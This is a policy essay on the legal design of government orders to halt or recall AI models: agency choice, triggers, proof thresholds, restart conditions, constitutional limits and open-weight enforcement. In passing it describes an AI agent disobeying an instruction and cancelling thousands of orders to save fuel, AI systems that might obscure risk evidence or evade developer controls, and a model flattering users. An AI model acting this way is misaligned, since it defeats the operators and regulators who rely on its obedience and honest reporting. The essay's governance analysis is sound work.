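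**Concurrence**, a rule that one agency may act only if another agrees, guards best against a hasty official, but it can keep the government from acting if one agency is understaffed or leaderless, as CISA has been. During the 2023 bank failures, the required approvals came within hours, but each body expected the others to agree. After *Slaughter*, concurrence between two executive agencies is also a weak check on the president, who can fire the leaders of both.

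A sensible division of power would let one agency briefly suspend a model on its own, after telling CISA and the regulators of affected industries what will go offline. A longer halt or permanent withdrawal would need approval from a court, which the president does not control. For the United States, the best lead agency would probably be a new regulator built around CAISI. If Congress will not create one, the next best choice is an office in the Commerce Department that includes CAISI and has a Senate-confirmed head, provided the office has no role in promoting AI exports.

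### How the candidates compare

Each American body is scored as if Congress had given it the power to halt a model but left its staff and other duties unchanged. The new regulator is scored as if it had taken over CAISI. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a body that cannot judge a model should not lead, however well it does on the other tests.

| Candidate | Legal reach | Access and staff | Speed | Independence | Published reasons | Restart |
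|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Good: already deals with developers and chip makers | Good: has CAISI | Good: acted within a day in June | Poor: promotes American AI | Fair: could publish them, but gave none in June | Good: CAISI can test repairs |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Fair: knows infrastructure operators better than developers | Fair: cyber experts, but too few | Good: used to emergencies | Fair: no industry to promote, but the president controls it | Good: can publish most directives | Fair: can judge cyber repairs only |
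| NSA and Defense Department | Poor: few powers over products sold to the public | Good: classified hacking tests | Good: can spot foreign attacks early | Poor: both use AI themselves | Poor: much of the evidence is secret | Fair: can test a repair but not explain the standard |
| FTC | Good: covers most companies that sell to the public | Poor: few model testers | Fair: commissioners must vote | Fair: no stake in AI, but the president can fire its members | Good: publishes complaints and orders | Poor: would rely on outside testers |
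| FCC | Poor: regulates networks, not AI companies | Poor: expertise is in communications | Fair: commissioners must vote | Fair: no AI to sell, but exposed to political pressure over speech | Good: publishes its rulings | Poor: would rely on outside testers |
| New AI regulator | Good: Congress can list every firm it needs | Good: takes over CAISI | Fair: needs months to set up | Fair: no competing mission, but the president can fire its head | Good: Congress can require them | Good: can test repairs itself |
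| Courts | Fair: can bind the parties to a case | Poor: depend on outside experts | Fair: days at best, once somebody sues | Good: judges serve for life | Good: publish written opinions | Poor: cannot run tests |

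## Writing the order: trigger, evidence, time limit, review and restart

Once lawmakers have chosen an agency, they still have to decide what allows it to order a halt, what the order must contain and how the halt ends.

### The trigger

A law can allow a halt after a model has done harm, when harm is imminent, or when its developer has broken a rule.

Past harm is the easiest trigger to prove and the hardest for an official to invent. But a law that requires it can't be used to prevent the first disaster, and it can leave a model running that has avoided causing harm only by luck. For example, an AI agent that nearly cuts off a hospital's power may be more dangerous than one that has already cost a company $100 million.

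If the trigger is imminent harm, the agency can act on a prediction. In the laws he surveyed, Perez found only two triggers that are based on risk and do not rely on the regulated company's own judgment: South Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems. The drafter also has to define "imminent." The useful test is how soon the agency must act, rather than how soon people will get hurt. If a model is giving out instructions for making a pathogen, the agency must act immediately even though an attack may be a year away, because nobody can take the instructions back.

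The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June includes the option of making breach of a duty the trigger for an order. An agency could act if a developer had not published its required risk reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, to make it harder for officials to invent a danger as a way to punish a company. But the agency then could not act on a danger that the evaluator had missed.

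Imminent serious harm is the best trigger for an emergency suspension. A developer's refusal to give testers access should be a separate ground for suspension. Otherwise, the developer could keep a dangerous model online by withholding the evidence.

### How much proof

American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. That is too strict for the first days of a halt, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, a the share of the harm that a halt would avert, L the daily loss if the danger is real, and C the daily cost of halting. A halt averts an expected p × a × L per day, so it is worthwhile if:

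p × a × L > C

Suppose halting a popular model costs $20 million a day, a real danger would cause losses of $1 billion a day, and a halt would prevent 80% of those losses. The halt is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2.5% likely, because 20 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000) is 0.025. If attackers could easily switch to another model, the halt might prevent only 10% of the losses, and the threshold would rise to 20%. The June order may have been such a case, since other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

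Delay is expensive when the danger is plausible. If p is 10% and a is 0.8, each day of waiting costs an expected $80 million. Five days cost $400 million, or $300 million after subtracting the cost of the halt.

These values are invented, and the rule leaves out a lot. It puts a price on deaths and treats an irreversible catastrophe as merely a larger loss. It doesn't account for the fact that the developer and its customers bear the cost of a halt that may mostly protect strangers. It also takes p as given, although p comes from officials who may be biased or badly informed.

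False alarms are another problem. If an agency halted 40 models that were each 2.5% likely to be dangerous, on average 39 of them would be safe. Even if the risk justified each halt, the agency would lose public trust, and developers might stop reporting flaws.

A law could require "reasonable grounds" for a suspension of a few days, meaning specific evidence that a competent tester would take seriously. For a longer halt, it could require proof that the danger is more likely real than not. The reason for a higher standard is that testers have had time to investigate. If they still cannot reproduce the danger after two weeks, it is probably less likely than it first seemed. Under the rule, the length of a halt is not itself a reason to raise the standard, because the benefits and losses from a halt both accumulate daily.

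### Who supplies the evidence

Developers know the most about their models and have the most to lose from a halt. Perez points out that even their good faith may not be enough. Anthropic warns in its own safety policy that future AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be able to obscure evidence.

Hospitals, banks and other customers often see failures before the developer does. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must report a serious incident first to the provider and then to the authorities. Perez would require the company to tell both at once. He would also require the authority to give a reasoned decision by a deadline whenever a customer presents credible evidence of danger.

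Outside evaluators can help if they do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic's framework suggests licensing them, paying them from a common industry fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The company's later draft bill does not include this licensing, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

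Employees are another source of information. California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

The agency should itself try to reproduce the danger before it gives the order or, in an emergency, within a day or two afterward. It should also give the company the evidence it needs to fix the flaw or contest the halt, confidentially if publication would help attackers.

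### From throttling to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises the hourly limit on requests to its model. People then build agents that run almost continuously, and some use them to undermine a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. This stops most of the misuse without shutting down the model.

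Each measure suits a different danger:

| Measure | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the model down | The harm requires many requests, as in a propaganda campaign | A single answer is enough |
| Block particular users | The developer can identify the attackers | They open new accounts |
| Disable a tool or capability | One function causes the harm | Users get around the restriction |
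| Forbid a use | Customers are careless but law-abiding | Customers intend the harm |
| Suspend the whole model | Nobody can isolate the danger | Equivalent models stay online |

The same calculation can help an agency choose between them. With L still at $1 billion, suppose disabling a model's hacking tools would avert 60% of the harm and cost $2 million a day, while suspending the model would avert 80% and cost $20 million a day. Disabling the tools is worthwhile if the danger is more than about 0.3% likely. Suspension would avert another 20% of the harm for another $18 million a day, which is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 9% likely.

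### Stopping safely and keeping the evidence

A halt can itself cause a disaster. In July 2013 a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by air brakes. Firefighters who came to put out a locomotive fire shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. Perez recounts that the air brakes then slowly lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

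An AI agent might similarly be halfway through moving money or updating medical records. The order should require the companies involved to list the agent's unfinished actions and complete or cancel each one. They should also revoke its passwords and other credentials before shutting down its server, so that a surviving copy cannot carry on.

The order should require the developer to keep the model's weights and activity logs, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. But weights can be stolen and the logs contain private conversations, so the order should limit who can access them.

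The developer also has to know that the order is real. A phone call reportedly preceded the June order, and a criminal who imitated such a call could take hospitals' software offline. The agency and each developer should therefore agree in advance on how to verify an order.

### Warning hospitals and banks

In 2013 passengers in a smoke-filled London Underground carriage pulled the alarm. When they saw no response, about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody told them. Customers of a halted model likewise need to know what will stop, when, and whom to call.

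Notice of a halt works only if the organizations that use the model have a fallback. Perez found that American continuity rules for hospitals, banks and power companies require emergency plans, but not the ability to provide the service without AI. He would require them to be able to provide a minimum level of service without it, such as triaging patients or authorizing payments.

An agency could give critical customers, such as hospitals, a few hours' warning or exempt them from the halt. An exemption makes sense if the danger comes from other users, such as criminals using the model to break into computers. It would be a mistake if the model itself were malfunctioning, because a faulty model could do more harm in a hospital than in most other places.

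### Expiry and the drilling ban that came back

An expiry date forces officials to look at the evidence again. For example, a suspension could last 14 days and be renewed once if there are new findings. But an agency may respond to a court defeat by reissuing nearly the same order.

After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters." Perez explains that the judge faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department's report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers endorsed the halt.

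The department withdrew the order and issued another with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the ruling because his injunction covered only the original order.

If an agency halted every model above a certain size because one had escaped from a test, it would face the same objection as the first drilling order, so it would need evidence that the other models shared the flaw. To prevent a repeat of the second drilling order, Congress could forbid a new halt based on the same facts, as the July FRONTIER Act does for provisional orders, and send any challenge to the judge who heard the first case.

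Ending the halt may not undo its economic damage. Rigs left the Gulf, permits for deepwater drilling fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. New safety rules probably caused part of the decline in permits.

### Who has to go to court

A law can require the agency to persuade a judge before it halts a model, or let it halt the model first and defend the order afterward. Anthropic's draft bill takes the first approach. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic could answer that today's powers are legally doubtful, and that a lawful order after two days may be worth more than an immediate one that a court overturns. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, but Stanciuc reports no promise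 to change the court requirement.

Anthropic's framework contains a better option than its bill. An agency could impose an emergency measure on its own, but the measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would therefore have to bring the case, and it could not keep the measure in force by delaying. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the company must ask for review.

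The US Clean Air Act comes close to this compromise. When there is no time to sue, the regulator can issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days.

### Conditions for a restart

The order should state what the developer has to fix, which test the repaired model must pass and who will certify the result, as the FAA did for the 737 MAX. "Make the model safe" is not a usable condition, because no one can prove that a model has no remaining flaws.

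A measurable condition would set a maximum success rate for attacks. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a new safeguard and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. They would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. These figures don't apply to attacks that the testers did not think of.

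The model should therefore return in stages, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did, starting with customers who can report problems quickly. The agency also needs a deadline for judging the repair, because otherwise it could extend the halt indefinitely by not answering.

### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to plan shipments and cut fuel costs. The agent runs on a hosted model, and the same developer sells both. The company has told the agent never to cancel an order without approval, but the agent cancels thousands to save fuel. Customers lose $40 million. Nobody dies, and the agent neither hides what it did nor resists shutdown. Other companies are still using the agent.

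The table treats the whole incident as happening in one jurisdiction at a time.

| Rules | Who could act | Is the incident enough? | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Only with evidence of a breach or systemic risk | Perhaps days if urgent; otherwise no deadline |
| South Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | No, because nobody's life or body is in danger | Not on these facts |
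| South Korea, Article 40 | Science minister | Only if the company broke a safety duty | After an investigation |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Competent agency, led by the science ministry | Probably, if lost business counts as property damage | As soon as officials learn of it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Probably, as a loss of control | Same day, after consulting two officials |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Probably not | After a ruling, if at all |

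In the EU, the AI Office supervises the agent because the same developer made both the agent and the model. But planning shipments is probably not a high-risk use, so the office would have few grounds to halt the agent itself. The office could act against the model, but an urgent order would require a threat of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest, and commercial losses might not qualify.

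The AI Kill Switch Act sets a minimum of $100 million for economic damage, but the U.S. House text sets no minimum for a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If a system disobeyed an instruction in order to save fuel, the company could argue that saving fuel was the goal it had set. Homeland Security could reply that the bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context." But the company would have 15 days to report the incident, so Homeland Security might hear about it too late to act the same day.

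Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could argue that 25 similar failures would reach the $1 billion threshold. But the draft covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls, and this agent disobeyed a customer. Under Anthropic's June framework, the developer might not have to report the incident, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

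A small change in the facts would reverse some of these results. If the canceled orders included medicines that patients needed that day, any central agency in South Korea could request a shutdown immediately.

### Free speech

An American developer could argue that a halt violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal judge and then an appeals panel agreed that the program's source code was speech. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine.

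The developer's better argument is that a halt restricts its users' speech. Halting a popular chatbot interrupts millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few harmful ones. The government could reply that it is regulating conduct rather than speech. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the law was not aimed at books. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok, which had 170 million American users, to be sold or shut down, because Congress was worried about China collecting their data.

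This reply works well for an agent that breaks into computers. It is weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a virus more contagious, because the danger comes from what the chatbot says. A judge would probably demand a stronger justification and a narrower order in the chatbot's case.

The developer could also call the halt a prior restraint, an order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterward. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept restrictions on a model's release as an administrative licensing system with procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case, requiring the censor to go to court, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision. The July FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable here because a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review.

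Even a well-drafted law would not protect an official who used it to punish a developer for its political views. A judge could detect such punishment more easily if the agency had to apply the same treatment to rival models with the same abilities.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means a hearing first. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to a licensing system, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose model already has paying customers would have a stronger claim than one still waiting for approval.

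In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterward. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that inspectors could close a dangerous surface mine immediately because its owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. In 1979 it had ruled that New York officials could suspend a horse trainer without a prior hearing after a drug test on his horse, but that the law was unconstitutional as applied to him because it did not assure him a prompt hearing after the suspension. A halt order is therefore more likely to fail in court because the review is slow than because there was no hearing beforehand.

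Due process also requires fair notice of what the law demands. A company that faces fines of $20 million a day has to be able to tell from the order which models, users and functions it must switch off.

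## Foreign providers and downloadable models

An agency can enforce a halt only against people and property that its country's courts can reach. A provider whose staff and servers are abroad may ignore the order. With an open-weight model, even a cooperative developer cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers.

### Hosted models that run abroad

The EU's AI Act requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and South Korea's AI Framework Act has a similar rule for large foreign companies. The EU representative keeps technical documents and answers the AI Office's questions. The office can also send it orders, but the representative usually cannot shut down servers in California or Hangzhou. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, so the office could lose its local contact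 when it needs one.

Fines work on companies with something to lose locally, such as a subsidiary or paying customers. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had no office in the EU when France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022. The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. In 2024 the Dutch regulator also fined Clearview and said the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

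Apple and Google are easier to reach because they do business almost everywhere. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content, but EU platform law left them to decide whether to remove it. The American law against TikTok gave app stores and hosting companies a much stronger incentive, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to keep using the app, or about $850 billion in all. In January 2025 TikTok went offline for about half a day, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. They restored it in February after the Trump administration assured them that it would not enforce the law. Threatening intermediaries with penalties can therefore stop a foreign service quickly, as long as they expect the penalties to be enforced.

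A foreign provider may also rent servers from a cloud company in the country that wants the halt. An agency there could order the company to cut the provider off, but Heim and colleagues warn that AI work will move to laxer countries unless many governments adopt the same system.

| Measure | What it can achieve | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Receives the order and answers questions | Everything, if the provider refuses |
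| Fine | Puts pressure on a provider with local sales or assets | The service, until the provider gives in |
| App-store removal | Stops new downloads and updates | Installed apps and the website |
| Network block, as with Grok | Cuts off most casual users | Access through VPNs, and all use abroad |
| Order to a local cloud company | Stops whatever runs on its servers | Servers elsewhere |

An agency might instead order the provider to halt the model worldwide. Courts disagree about such orders, and Perez contrasts two cases. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal of links under European privacy law. A few months after the Canadian ruling, a federal judge in California barred its enforcement in the United States. A worldwide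 halt order could likewise fail in the provider's home country, where enforcement would matter most.

### China's rule for services from abroad

Article 20 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires the Cyberspace Administration of China to act if a service from outside the mainland breaks Chinese law. The agency must "notify the relevant bodies to employ technical measures and other necessary measures," according to the Library of Congress. The law firm CMS explains that, in practice, the authorities may block the service.

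The CAC does not need the provider's cooperation, or even its address. Perez notes that the article is unusual in directing one agency to enlist others. The article also targets the service rather than its users. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) notes that the measures do not explicitly prohibit Chinese companies or consumers from using offshore services.

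Another country could copy this division of labor, in which one agency identifies the dangerous service and internet providers, app stores and cloud companies carry out the order. But China's trigger would be a poor one to copy, because it covers any breach of Chinese law, including the country's speech rules. Blocking would also be less effective in most democracies, which do not filter internet traffic at their borders as China does. Even in China, it is hard to tell what Article 20 added, because ChatGPT was already unavailable there when the measures took effect.

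### What an order can reach after the weights are public

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

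An agency could still order the developer to close its own chatbot and official download page, but that alone may accomplish little. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that when Italy acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025, anyone could still download the weights.

Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub are a better target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes removal from these sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can find copies elsewhere. In March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites, but the weights kept spreading through file-sharing networks.

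A site can find exact copies of a file automatically. American law already requires online platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies of nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. But a model retrained even slightly is a different file, so a search for exact copies would miss it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes hidden signals that can help trace a modified model to its source, though they are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights.

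The sites also have trouble enforcing their own rules. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of Hugging Face and another site, Civitai, for terms associated with sexual deepfakes found over 29,000 models. Many of these may be harmless, since the terms included "girl" and "realistic." But the paper also reports that some prohibited models stayed available after the sites had tried to remove them.

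None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed is directed at these sites. He would let an agency order them and computing providers to interrupt dangerous activity in an emergency. CEPS calls for giving the sites legal duties in Europe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that the sites remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse, but this would be too slow for a model that is dangerous from the day it is released. Any such rule would also push some downloads to sites beyond its reach, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China.

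**Cloud companies** can do the most to restrict the largest models, which need the most hardware. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights but stores most of them in roughly half a byte, so it takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one such chip. Cutting off rented servers would stop many people from running R1, but far fewer from running gpt-oss-120b. People can also compress larger models to run on less hardware, with some loss of quality. A cloud company can remove a model from its own catalog more easily than it can tell whether a customer is running a private copy.

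Businesses that build products on the model have names, addresses and assets, so an agency can order them to stop. The developer often can't, because it has already licensed the model to them. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 license, which grants permanent permission to use the model as long as users follow its terms. The developer can still record who downloads a model, and an agency could use those records to send recall notices. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual abuse imagery, notes that developers often require contact details before a download but cannot control what happens afterward.

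That would work well for a malfunction, because most businesses want to know if their software is dangerous, but it would do little about deliberate misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Those people are unlikely to delete the models on request.

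In theory, governments could stop private copies through the chips that run them. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. But withholding renewal would also stop everything else running on the chip, and the proposals would not help with chips people already own.

### What "recall" means for downloaded weights

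The AI Act defines recall only for systems, as measures "aiming to achieve" a system's return or the disabling of its use. Neither this definition nor Article 93, which gives the European Commission its power over models, specifies what the provider of an open-weight model must do about copies others have downloaded.

The word "aiming" suggests that, if a court applied the same definition to models, a provider could comply by taking reasonable steps, even if some copies survived. It could delete its download page, ask hosting sites to remove copies and warn known users. On a stricter reading, the provider would have to disable every copy, which is impossible, and could be fined for failing. A court would probably reject that reading as disproportionate.

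The Commission would also have trouble acting against people who modify the weights. Under its 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less, so Article 93 would not apply to whoever did it. A national authority could still act against a product built on the modified model if the product fell within the limited procedure for AI systems.

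### Do halts drive users to Chinese models?

Maldonado warns that sudden halts push customers toward Chinese open-weight models. Under Maldonado's proposed test, the government should show that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American hosted model.

Customers have alternatives. CEPS cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular leaderboard. But Maldonado does not say how many customers switched after the brief June halt.

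Her test makes sense when the danger is misuse, because attackers can switch models too, but it doesn't suit a malfunction. If a hosted agent is deleting its customers' files, stopping it protects those customers even if an equally capable Chinese model is available. A temporary lead can also help against misuse. CEPS estimates that open models are about six months behind, which would give hospitals and software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. CEPS adds that this helps only if early access extends beyond companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

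A government can still keep the power to halt hosted models. For open-weight models, Maldonado proposes evaluation before publication, while someone can still stop the release. Bengio and colleagues say those tests should account for attackers who retrain the model. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models this way and reported that versions it had retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. A developer can also offer a model to progressively larger groups before publishing the weights, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing this material can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defenses added later, though it may also remove useful knowledge.

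Testing each release separately can still miss a large risk that builds up from small, acceptable ones. No American or European rule can stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights on a Chinese site. Agencies outside China could act against hosting sites and businesses in their own countries, which would slow the model's spread without ending it.

### Halts that cut off users in other countries

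The provider's home government can easily halt a hosted model for the whole world, including allies who had no part in the decision. In June, those allies included Britain, whose request for an exemption failed, and the EU. CEPS wrote that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that the shutdown showed Washington could cut off such access overnight.

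No major AI agreement appears to require a government to warn or consult others before a halt. In his survey, Perez found no binding stop provision in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the G7's code of conduct or the OECD's AI principles. The convention commits its members to exchange relevant information, but they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, the ground on which the United States acted in June.

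Governments could adapt a rule from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a country that significantly disrupts international travel or trade to control a disease must generally inform the World Health Organization within 48 hours and explain its reasons. An AI version would require a government to explain a halt to the countries that lose access to the model, without giving them a veto or revealing the flaw to attackers. It might need penalties for late reporting, because many governments restricted travel in early 2020 without reporting it on time.

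### Proposals for cross-border warnings

Governments also need to hear about dangerous incidents abroad before they can decide whether to order a halt. Just Security calls the spread of sexual deepfakes made with Grok an "easy case", since child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere, but says the world still failed to handle it together.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Three kinds would qualify immediately, even before anyone was hurt: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Similarly, the health regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. By contrast, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly don't require a company to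 report an incident until it has caused harm.

Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents tested warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. The criteria caught a state-sponsored cyberattack and a large number of deepfakes that might have seemed minor one at a time. But they classed an autonomous agent's strategic misbehavior as warranting only an alert and excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would miss a real emergency.

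Any such system would also need someone to receive the reports and pass them on. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* advocates common reporting rules, secure information sharing, early warnings and coordinated responses. The organization's report on cross-border incidents calls existing mechanisms "inadequate," according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Perez adds that the report recommends giving the bodies that would have to act on incident data a legal right to it.

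Chatham House suggests starting with existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the United Nations' digital office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents. Neither step would need a new treaty. Its *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international rules tend to follow disasters, as nuclear safety agreements followed Chernobyl, and that they work best when the institutions and expertise are already in place.

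Without binding rules, an international response depends on volunteers. Starting in late 2008, the Conficker worm spread to millions of computers, and security companies and internet registries formed a group to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do." The group largely kept the worm's creators from using the infected computers, but it could not make the computers' owners remove the worm.
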